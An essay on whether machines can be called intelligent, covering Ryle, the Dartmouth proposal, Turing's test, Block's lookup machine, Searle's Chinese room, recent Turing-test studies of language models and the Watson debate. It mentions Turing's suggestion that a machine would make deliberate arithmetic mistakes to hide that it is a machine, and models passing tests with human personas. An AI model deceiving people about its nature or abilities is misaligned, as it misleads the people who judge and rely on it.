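# Can Machines Be Called Intelligent? The Word, Its Critics, and What It Does to Forecasts and Safety Claims

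## What people mean when they call something intelligent

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a branch of computer science and the common name for the systems it produces. Four researchers gave the field that name in 1955, in a funding proposal for a summer workshop, and people have argued ever since over whether "intelligence" is accurate. Engineers and investors freely apply the word to machines that play games, translate or prove theorems. Critics reply that this confuses what a system does with what a mind does. The psychologist Henry Schlinger calls intelligence itself a myth, while the computer scientist Erik Larson says that only of the idea of a generally intelligent machine. The dispute matters outside philosophy because forecasts about AI, and many claims about its dangers, depend on what "intelligent" means.

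AI experts disagree about the word as much as anyone else. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) collects several verdicts on recent systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that today's language models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that current systems are less smart than a house cat. A team that examined GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, thought it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of general AI. Nguyen argues that each speaker has a different facet of intelligence in mind, such as performance, reasoning or efficiency, and that a separate term for each would make the dispute easier to untangle. That probably explains much of the disagreement, but speakers also use the word for different purposes, and the same speaker may switch purposes from one sentence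 to the next.

### Four uses and three inferences

A commentator on a computer chess match can go from praising a move to crediting the program with a mind without noticing the change of subject. When the program gives up a rook and checkmates its opponent six moves later, the commentator calls the sacrifice intelligent, which is praise for a performance. After a few more games, the commentator calls the program itself intelligent. This ascribes an ability to the program, and so makes a claim about games nobody has seen yet. When a viewer asks why the program keeps winning, the commentator credits its superior intelligence, now using a noun for something inside the machine that produces the moves. By the end of the evening, the commentator is attributing a mind to the program, saying that it "wanted" the queens off the board and "understands" endgames better than its opponent does.

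A system's performance is what observers have seen it do on given tasks, and its ability is what they can rely on it to do, including on tasks they have not seen it attempt. In these terms, the commentator drew three inferences: from performance to a general ability, from an ability to a single inner cause, and from an ability to a mind that understands, wants or feels. The second inference risks an error philosophers call reification, which is treating an abstract label for behaviour as a thing that exists and causes the behaviour.

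The three inferences are not fallacies in themselves, and we often make them safely about people without noticing. A stranger who plays strong chess can very likely also follow a conversation, learn a card game and find the way home. Each inference needs its own evidence when it is made about a machine.

Chess is a good example because AI researchers themselves once took skill at it as a sign of a general ability. Schank and Riesbeck recall that chess and problem solving dominated the early field largely because such tasks were especially hard, and hard tasks seemed to exhibit intelligence. Schank (1991) writes in *Where's the AI?* that researchers hoped to learn something about solving problems in general, but learned instead that people are mostly specific problem solvers, who depend on knowledge of the matter at hand. The chess programs used brute-force search, which shed no light on how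 to represent and apply such knowledge. They could play chess, but that ability did not extend to other tasks. By 1991 toy shops sold chess programs, and no one claimed that they were AI.

It is hard to judge from performance alone how far an ability extends. Schank describes a colleague at Yale in 1974 whose program recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten. When Schank asked how it worked, he learned that it compared each sound with a stored prototype of each number. He concluded that the method would never extend to speech in general, because it would need hundreds of thousands of prototypes. Seventeen years later he conceded that a program of that size had become conceivable. Knowing the method gave him a better basis for a forecast than a count of correct answers would have, but the forecast was still open to revision.

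A shared name can encourage the same inference about a whole industry. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that putting protein folding, chess and translation under the label "AI" suggests a single technology that does all of them, and therefore one that learns flexibly. They are, she says, separate systems built for separate purposes. She is right about a chess engine and a protein-folding program. Her objection is weaker for a large language model, which translates, writes code and answers questions about chemistry with one set of internal settings. Someone has to measure how general such a model's ability is.

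### Ryle and the category mistake

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the best-known argument against treating intelligence as an inner cause. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked a view he traced to Descartes, that a person consists of a public body and a private mind, and that hidden episodes in the mind lie behind whatever the body does cleverly. He called this view "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and held that it rests on a category mistake, which is to treat a concept as if it belonged to the wrong logical type.

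Ryle's main illustration is a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who tours the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything on the tour fits together, and the visitor wrongly expected one more item of the same kind. He also describes a foreigner at a cricket match who has identified the bowler, the batsmen and the fielders, and asks which of them supplies the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, and "performing a task keenly is not performing two tasks".

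On this view, "intelligently", like "keenly", describes how someone argues or drives. It does not report a second process behind the arguing or driving. Ryle supports this with a regress argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* sets out. If an act were intelligent only when intelligent thinking came before it, that thinking, which can also be done well or badly, would need earlier intelligent thinking, and so on without end. Some intelligent acts must therefore happen without intelligent thinking beforehand. The argument is sound, but it does not rule out explaining intelligent acts by steps that are themselves neither intelligent nor stupid, such as the additions and comparisons inside a computer.

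Many readers have called Ryle a behaviourist, meaning someone who thinks psychology should explain behaviour by its circumstances and history, without appeal to inner mental causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the label because, on its reading, Ryle never proposed to translate mental words into lists of behaviour. It reads him as observing that people have workable ways of settling whether someone is vain or clever, and that a theory which hides the answer inside the head makes that practice mysterious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, uses the analogy of a bank balance. A balance is a summary of what the bank is disposed to do, such as honour payments up to a limit and hand out notes on request, rather than an object in the vault. A customer can understand it perfectly without knowing how the bank works internally.

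Defenders of machine intelligence can cite Ryle in support. If "intelligent" describes how something is done, then someone who has watched a program play, adapt and recover from its errors, and still asks where the intelligence is, is like Ryle's visitor who has seen the colleges and still asks where the University is. Pointing out that the program contains only arithmetic does not help the sceptic much, because a person contains only cells.

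Critics can use Ryle too, because he separated intelligent capacities from habits. In his account, people act skilfully when they are ready to correct their lapses, improve on their successes and learn from the example of others. A drilled routine does not qualify, however smoothly it runs. A chess program that falls into the same trap every time fails by that standard. An enthusiast who explains the program's victories by the intelligence within it also makes the visitor's mistake, treating intelligence as something separate from the program's abilities, just as the visitor took the university to be one more building.

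Ryle is less helpful on how far a machine's ability extends. Dennett notes that Ryle said almost nothing about mechanisms and took it on faith that discoveries about the brain would shed little light on his questions. Nobody can list everything a large neural network is disposed to do, the way a bank can list what it will do for a depositor, so predicting how one will behave on an untried task may require looking inside, as Schank did with the ten numbers. How a machine works can be good evidence about its abilities even if "intelligent" doesn't name any part of it.

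### The Dartmouth wording and McDermott's complaint

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. It did not define intelligence, which Nguyen attributes to the practical aim of securing funds. *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, notes that the four used the phrase "artificial intelligence" throughout without quotation marks or any other sign that it was new, perhaps because they thought its meaning obvious.

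The typescript comes closest to a definition in a notice at the end, above a list of people interested in the subject. There, McCarthy and colleagues wrote that the problem, for present purposes, is to get a machine to act "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The notice refers to the workshop's participants in the past tense, so it probably dates from after the summer of 1956, although many writers give the year as 1955, including Gonçalves (2024) in *Passed the Turing Test*. Gonçalves also connects the wording with Alan Turing's earlier proposal to judge a machine by its conversation.

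The sentence is useful as a working target because engineers can observe behaviour and can aim at it without a theory of mind. But it leaves open which behaviour counts, and how much of it. Most people would think someone gifted if they multiplied ten-digit numbers in an instant, and a pocket calculator can do that too. The sentence also leaves open how the machine should produce the behaviour, so a machine could meet the target even if the opening conjecture about describing every feature of intelligence were false.

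Gonçalves quotes Turing's 1948 remark that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Schank's account of AI fits this remark. He wrote that chess programs and optical character readers were AI as long as it was unclear how to make them work, and that people then got used to them.

The Dartmouth sentence applies the word "intelligent" to a machine's behavior when people would use it "if a human were so behaving." But when people call a human chess player intelligent, they take for granted the other things that human chess players can do. A machine can meet the Dartmouth condition by playing chess without being able to do any of them. Anyone who hears "intelligent" in its ordinary sense will then assume, without evidence, that the machine has those abilities too, and so infer a general ability from its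 performance at chess.

Twenty years later Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, complained that his colleagues were doing this to themselves. His paper appeared in a computing society's AI newsletter in April 1976, and the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists what he called "wishful mnemonics" among the three mistakes the paper focused on. A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to a piece of code. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later revived the phrase, and the web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage she quoted. McDermott wrote that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, above all himself. He suggested that the researcher instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

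The test takes little effort and works on any label. It removes the support that a claim gets from the name alone, but it does not prove that a program lacks understanding. A loop called G0034 might turn out to do everything we expect of understanding, and its author would then be justified in using the word. The commentator's chess program can still be called a good chess player after the test, but the remarks about what it wanted would need a fresh argument.

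### Language models and the terms used to rate them

Much of the present dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with text prediction. The model receives a passage split into small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6. The error is then −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whereas a probability of 0.9 would give an error of about 0.11. An algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further by reward. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring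 answers more likely. The grades may come from human preferences, from a second model that imitates those preferences, or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. "Reward" here means a number in an update rule, and McDermott's test is worth applying to the word before concluding that a model wants its reward.

Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score records performance, but people commonly read it as a measure of ability. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, object that a score reflects both a system's capacity and what it was exposed to in training. A model may fail a question because its training didn't cover the subject, or pass because the question was in its training text. They regard this as a flaw in any measurement of what a system can currently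 do. That is a fair warning about older tests, but it seems too strong as a general claim, because questions written after training ends at least rule out simple recall of the answers.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but it has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale that runs from "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than everyone. Both are based on what a system achieves. Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which is thinking by comparable means, and note that a system could have either without the other. Superintelligence extends the human-level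 sense to AI that would greatly exceed people in nearly all intellectual tasks. The definition covers what such a system could do, not whether it would have aims of its own.

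## A machine that converses by looking up its answers

Five years before the Dartmouth application, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a way to argue about machine intelligence without first defining it. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing wrote that answering it from the normal use of "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a test of conversation. The philosopher Ned Block later described a machine that would pass such a test by looking up every reply in a list, and argued that it would have no intelligence.

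### Turing's test and his two forecasts

Turing started from a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version researchers now usually run, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

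Typing hides voices and faces, and lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet and solves a small chess problem. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he suggests that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

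Turing conceded that a machine might fail the game because it thought in a way quite unlike a person. This objection does not apply to a machine that plays well, so he treated success as good evidence of thinking and failure as inconclusive. To those who said that only a conscious machine could think, he replied that we never observe other people's consciousness, but politely assume that everyone thinks. He also compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He doubted that a sceptic would still call a machine an easy contrivance, such as a recording switched on at the right moment, if it could defend the wording of its sonnet under sustained questioning.

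Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was only a prediction, though many people have since taken it for the pass mark. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". His own argument against opinion polls implies that such a change in usage would not show that machines think.

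### Block's machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He first strengthened the idea so that his objection would not depend on a minor defect in Turing's test.

One defect is that the human judge may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. Block's example of a mindless one was ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If a user mentioned a father, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block therefore dropped the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. Another defect is that an intelligent being may fail because it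 is paralysed or chooses to act stupid, so Block required only the capacity to reply sensibly. Under his revised definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Block then described a machine that meets this definition:

1. Fix the length of the conversation at, say, one hour. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and the language has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.
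2. Have a large team of programmers pick out every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. Store these conversations as a tree. Each possible opening remark has one stored reply, each reply leads to every remark the interrogator might make next, and each of those has a stored reply of its own.
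4. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply it finds there.

The machine can answer anything the interrogator might type during the hour, so it has a real ability and not just a good record on the questions someone happened to ask. Block nevertheless judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it in advance.

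The number of possible conversations grows very quickly with length. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000^50, or 10^150, possible strings of 50 words. Most are gibberish, but if just one in 10^50 made sense, 10^100 would remain, far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block's own estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, with 100 sentences in an hour, gives 10^1500 strings. The tree is smaller because it branches only at the interrogator's 50 sentences, but it still has 10^750 paths.

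Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism. He took Ryle's book to be a direct attack on that view. Block claimed only that at least one way of producing the behaviour, looking it up, does not count as intelligent. On his view, a machine need not work like a person to be intelligent. He imagined that we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, and then discovered that their minds worked by quite different steps from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

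An obvious objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answered with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves into the other game. Once we learn this, we stop crediting Jones with the chess, and we do so under the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". The example is convincing, and it also shows why Turing's oral examination can fail, since a machine that has stored all the answers can get through questioning that would expose a pupil who has memorised only some of them.

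### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a conversation such a machine could sustain in the real universe. The calculations for Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assume that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, or 16.7 bits a second. A conversation of t seconds can then go 2^(16.7t) different ways. If the store holds N bits, and needs at least one bit for each conversation, the longest test the machine can pass is

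t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber imagined a spherical store as big as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across. It would hold roughly 5 × 10^183 bits, enough for a conversation of 37 seconds. Each further second requires a table about 100,000 times larger, so a universe ten times older would add less than one second. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the store cuts the limit to 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could converse for under six seconds.

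So a real machine that keeps up a sensible conversation for five minutes, whatever the interrogator says, must be working out at least some of its replies rather than looking up whole conversations. In a shorter article, Shieber concludes more generally that the test itself can reveal the extra conditions that critics such as Block want to add to good behaviour.

Block had anticipated the objection that such a machine would be too large to build. He replied that his argument needs the machine only to be logically possible, because the view he was attacking is a claim about what intelligence is. In the same way, a definition of life would be refuted if it implied that paper clips were alive, even if we had no better definition. This reply works against anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse, but it is little help to someone judging an actual machine, who can safely ignore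 one that would have to be larger than the universe.

Block's suggestion of a hybrid is harder to dismiss, because a hybrid does not need an entry for every conversation and so Shieber's limit does not apply to it. Real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a small number of stored trees and some tricks like ELIZA's. An interrogator would expose it only by asking something the tricks could not handle, so the value of a pass depends heavily on the questions.

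Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could exclude machines whose search grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that this concedes his point, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He seems right, and anyone who cites Shieber's calculation as evidence of real processing has also accepted that the processing matters.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, defends an account in terms of behaviour alone, and does so by giving up the claim to define intelligence. He calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough,

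- general, or appropriate in many different circumstances;
- flexible, or able to change when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or changed for the better by its earlier dealings with the world.

Coelho Mollo intends these as working criteria for scientists who study people, animals and machines, and he expects them to fail in contrived cases. He therefore sets Block's machine aside as physically impossible and irrelevant. He thinks how a system works helps explain its intelligence but is not part of the test for it. Highly general and flexible behaviour, for instance, may require internal representations that a system can store, reuse and recombine. The criteria are demanding enough that he denies the chess computer Deep Blue was intelligent, because its good choices were confined to one game. His approach suits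 most practical purposes, but it doesn't help anyone predict which of two systems will fail on the next task when both have behaved alike on everything tried so far.

### Searle's room and the question of understanding

People often mention Block's machine together with the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. When characters come in, he follows the rules and passes out others, which readers outside take for a Chinese speaker's answers, though he understands none of it. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in four steps: programs only manipulate symbols by their form; form is not sufficient for meaning; understanding involves meaning; so a program is not sufficient for understanding.

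Searle argues that running a program, however sophisticated, is not enough for conscious understanding, the kind a person has on grasping what a sentence says. He challenges the inference from an ability to a mind that understands, but does not dispute the ability. Block objects specifically to the method of looking up answers. In a note on Searle, he maintains that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, so he would want to know how a program works before judging it.

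The best-known answer, called the systems reply, is that the man is only part of the room, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still understand nothing. Loginov and colleagues challenge this response by imagining a tiny demon that carries signals between a Chinese speaker's neurons, exactly as the brain's own chemicals did. The speaker surely still understands Chinese, whether or not the demon does. Perhaps asking whether the man in the room understands is a similar category mistake. They acknowledge that Searle could reply that the speaker is in touch with the world through perception and action, while the man has only symbols.

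They object that the room, as Searle described it, probably could not pass an unrestricted test. Conversation depends on time, place and what the speakers are doing, as the words "now" and "here" show. If the room can handle all this, it is less obvious that nothing in it understands. If it cannot, it is not an example of passing without understanding. They apply the same argument to a room that learns from patterns in text, as a language model does. The objection seems stronger against Searle's original rulebook than against modern systems, since a program can read a clock without anyone crediting it with understanding. But they claim only that Searle has not proved his conclusion, and they are persuasive on that point, since his story relies on our intuition about the man, who may be the wrong thing to ask about.

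### Language models take the test

Machines can now pass a Turing test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had judges talk to one hidden partner at a time for five minutes. The judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. This version of the test is relatively easy for a machine because the judge has no person to compare it with.

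*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used the harder design. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research volunteers, and they played 1,023 games. If interrogators guessed at random, the machine would win 50% of the time. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with background on the game and recent news. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

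| Machine | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people it played against in both groups. In a follow-up of 396 games of 15 minutes each, the newer GPT-5 won 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Turing's first forecast has come true, some decades later than he predicted. It was also easy to meet. Even without its persona, GPT-4.5 was correctly identified only 64% of the time, and ELIZA's 77% was seven points above his limit of 70%. His forecast about words has held up less well, because when Geoffrey Hinton says that language models understand, other researchers still contradict him.

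The result is less impressive as a measure of general intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its parameters, so the score cannot be measuring how much the model knows or how well it reasons. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and he and Jones now say the test measures humanlikeness. They do not accept that simple tricks explain the result, because a machine must seem more human than half of its real opponents to reach 50%. That is fair, but the machine is still beating them at matching an interrogator's idea of a person. Several interrogators, for example, judged ELIZA to be the human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude.

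Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, predicted that language models were unlikely to pass because developers build them to be exceptionally correct, while the test rewards ordinary, fallible behaviour. He allowed that training on normal mistakes might change this, but considered it a serious scientific challenge. In practice, a written persona was enough for models to pass. His explanation has held up better than his prediction, since the same models did much worse without a persona.

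Later experiments show that results depend heavily on the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, in which the researchers had expected the model to struggle with the language and culture. Judges' final answers were correct in 47% of the games and wrong in 44%, although there were only 36 games. Speech is harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified recorded dialogues correctly 73% of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models judged one another in group discussions, and the people still gave some recognisable but unreliable signs of being human.

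### Why a language model is not a lookup table

GPT-4.5 is too small to be a version of Block's machine that takes its stored replies from the internet instead of from programmers. For scale, LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion parameters, or 4 × 10^11. The 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, about 11 of them from the interrogator. If the interrogator had only a million possible messages to choose from each time, a tree would need (10^6)^11, or 10^66, branches, far more than the model could store. The model instead computes every reply from the same parameters, even in conversations that contain sequences of words nobody has written before.

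Still, language models can reproduce passages from their training text, and some of their replies may be closer to recall than to reasoning. This makes them more like Block's hybrid, with its stored trees and tricks, than his pure table. Five minutes of small talk will not show how much of each reply is recall. A tester can learn more by asking new kinds of questions or examining the computation directly.

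What passing the test shows therefore depends on one's view of intelligence. Turing would politely assume that a machine that held its own under sustained questioning thinks, as we assume of each other, though he had more searching questions in mind than most of these interrogators asked. Coelho Mollo's criteria require evidence from many kinds of task, of which casual conversation is one. Searle would say that passing is no evidence of understanding. On Block's view, passing leaves the question open, because a language model does far more than look things up, but he thought intelligence required a certain "richness" of processing. He guessed that this richness had to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admitted that he could not say much more.

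## IBM's Watson and Schlinger's argument that intelligence is a myth

Block held that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside it. The psychologist Henry Schlinger argues that psychologists were wrong to start treating intelligence as something a person has. Schlinger is a behaviour analyst, a behaviourist in the tradition of B. F. Skinner. He published *Intelligence: Real or Artificial?* in 1992 and a wider attack on the concept in 2003. In 2012 he joined a debate over whether Watson, a computer IBM had built to play a quiz show, could ever become human. His opponent, also a behaviourist, rejected inner causes as firmly as he did but disagreed with him about Watson.

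### How a label becomes a cause

Schlinger (2003), in *The Myth of Intelligence*, attacks a picture that psychologists had held since the early twentieth century. On that picture, intelligence is a distinct faculty, or several, of which each person has a more or less fixed amount, and conventional tests can measure the amount. He charges it with two errors, reification and circular reasoning. They combine into one argument:

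1. People do things that others call intelligent, such as solving a puzzle quickly.
2. Observers turn the adjective into a noun and speak of these people's intelligence.
3. They then offer the noun as the cause of what the people did.
4. Their only evidence for this cause is the behaviour they wanted to explain.

The third step is the reification, and the fourth makes the explanation circular. Suppose a girl called Anna scores 130 on an IQ test, which puts her in roughly the top 2% of her age group. Her father asks why she did so well, and the psychologist answers that she is highly intelligent. When he asks how the psychologist knows, the psychologist points to the 130. The score is being explained by intelligence, but it is also the only evidence given for that intelligence, so the father hasn't learned why Anna did well. This reasoning does more harm after a low score, because a teacher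 who hears that a boy scored 75 because he lacks intelligence may never check whether he could read the instructions.

Schlinger concludes that the word "intelligence" is only "a label for various behaviors in their contexts", and he calls any richer notion of it a myth. He still writes about measuring and teaching intelligent behaviour, so he seems to reject the idea of an inner quantity, not the observation that some people solve problems better than others. He recommends replacing that idea with a functional analysis, which identifies the conditions a behaviour depends on. A behaviourist would ask what Anna had practised, whether she does as well with unfamiliar materials, and whether other children catch up once someone teaches them the steps.

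In a 1979 experiment, recounted by the philosopher of education Jane Gatley in *Education without intelligence* (2025), the psychologist Robert Serpell gave English and Zambian children the same test in different materials. The English children did better with pen and paper, and the Zambian children did better with wire, which they were used to handling. Neither group had an advantage with clay, which was new to both. A psychologist who had used only pen and paper could easily have concluded that the English children had more of an inner faculty.

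In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, the philosopher Gökhan Akbay makes a related charge against the whole field of intelligence testing. He argues that psychologists defined, measured and explained intelligence in a circle, using each activity to refine the others without making progress. But he allows that every young science has to start this way, and that the process can lead to better instruments and better theory. Early students of heat needed thermometers to study temperature, and some understanding of temperature to tell whether a thermometer was any good. They got past this problem because their readings turned out to predict other things, such as when a liquid would boil. A measure can therefore start out circular, as long as it eventually predicts something besides itself.

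### Watson and the long patterns of behaviour

In February 2011 Watson beat the two most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 against their $24,000 and $21,600. *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) traces several of its strategies to research on question answering at MIT. According to Northwestern University's *View from the Intersection* (2012), Watson processed more than 100 million pages of text into an internal form that its programs could search and combine. It used machine learning to determine from experience which strategies tended to succeed with which types of question, and large amounts of hardware to answer fast enough for television.

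The same article described a hypothetical Watson-like system that could answer a scientist's questions from the scientist's own documents. This infers a more general ability from Watson's quiz performance, which is only limited evidence for it. By the article's own account, Watson's kind of question answering involves retrieving facts or combining them in straightforward ways. Unlike a *Jeopardy!* clue, a scientist's question often has no short answer that somebody has already written down.

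In *The Behavior Analyst* in 2012, the psychologist Howard Rachlin considered what it would take to make Watson human, and imagined an improved version, Watson II. Four commentaries followed, including Schlinger's, and Rachlin answered them all in *Our Overt Behavior Makes Us Human*. Rachlin and Schlinger both call the computer "he". McDermott's test applies here too, so their arguments should work as well for a machine called G0034.

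Rachlin held that words such as "conscious", "angry" or "rational" name patterns in a person's outward behavior over a long time. In his view, a mental state is related to single acts as a melody is to its notes. Someone who hears one note can't tell which melody it belongs to, and looking inside the violin won't help. Rachlin agreed with many neuroscientists that the mind is a physical pattern, but he looked for that pattern in a person's behavior over months and years rather than across the brain at one moment.

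Rachlin also had an unusual answer to the complaint that mental words are wrongly treated as causes. If someone asks why a man is hammering a nail, we can say that he is fastening a board, that he is fastening it to build a floor, or that the floor is part of a house that will shelter his family. Each answer explains the act by placing it in a larger pattern of activity, without referring to an event in the man's head that moved his arm. Rachlin, following Aristotle, called such patterns final causes. He thought the mind causes behaviour only in this sense, so a mental noun can help explain behaviour without the reification that Schlinger objects to.

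On this view, Watson fell short in its behaviour. It could answer quiz questions, but it lacked the long-term patterns of behaviour that Rachlin thought humans had evolved. He lists sobriety, moderation, cooperation with others, morality and rationality, along with the language that reflects and organises them. Elsewhere in the reply, he says Watson would need self-control, social cooperation and altruism for its behaviour to approach a human's. For Rachlin, a builder who produced these patterns in Watson II would have made it human, whether or not its mechanism resembled a nervous system.

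### Schlinger's and McDowell's objections

Schlinger objected that Watson would have "no private world to experience and, thus, to describe". As Rachlin quotes him, he thought people most often use the word "conscious" for our habit of talking, often silently, about our surroundings, our behaviour and our feelings. Other people teach us this habit by asking what we are doing, why we did it and how we feel. To say how we feel, we need senses directed at our bodies as well as at the outside world. Schlinger argued that Watson II could not describe how it felt without senses directed at its own body.

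This position is consistent with Schlinger's *The Myth of Intelligence* and his 2008 paper *Consciousness is nothing but a word*, listed by Behavior Analysis History, though the titles may suggest otherwise. A behaviourist can deny that "intelligence" or "consciousness" names an inner cause and still count silent speech as behaviour that is hard for others to observe.

Rachlin replied that people ask how someone feels because they live and work with that person and want to predict what he or she will do next. On this view, an honest "I'm angry" is mainly a forecast based on how the speaker has behaved in similar circumstances. A man can therefore sincerely say he is angry and his wife can correctly tell him that he isn't, since she may have observed his behaviour more closely than he has. Rachlin also imagines his wife asking what he thought of the people they met at dinner. If he calls them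 a pair of creeps, he is talking about the people, and it would be odd to suppose that he is reporting sentences he has just muttered to himself.

He then put a dilemma to Schlinger, who had agreed that consciousness is "in the behavior, not the mechanism". The senses that register the state of one's own body work through chemical and electrical events in nerves. If those events are mechanism, then by Schlinger's own rule a machine's lack of them can't settle whether it is conscious. If consciousness is instead the perception of silent speech, then something has to perceive that speech, and explaining this perception may require a further one. The first half of the dilemma is effective against Schlinger, but less so against someone who never accepted his rule and thinks that pain is more than a prediction that one will wince.

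The psychologist J. J. McDowell classed Rachlin with the eliminative materialists, who would remove conscious experience from the scientific account of the world, and drew on John Searle and other philosophers who take experience to be an evident fact. Rachlin replied that he did not want to remove consciousness. He thought patterns of behaviour were at least as real as the acts that make them up, and he rejected only introspection as a scientific method, because in his view a century of it had produced little of value. As a pragmatist, he accepted that his theory should be judged by whether it led to better ways of changing behaviour, not by whether Searle found it credible.

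McDowell also proposed testing Watson on rotating shapes in the imagination and on picking the odd picture out of a set. Rachlin replied that Watson could probably pass both tests with a little tweaking, but that nobody would then take it for a human being. He preferred what he called the tough Turing test, which covers sensation, perception, imagination, thought, love, anger, hope and fear. He thought that if a machine passed this test but failed at rotating shapes, denying that it was human would offend our common morality. His criticism of narrow tests is sound and has held up well. His own test is much harder to run, because an examiner would have to observe the machine for a long time to judge, for example, whether it loved anyone.

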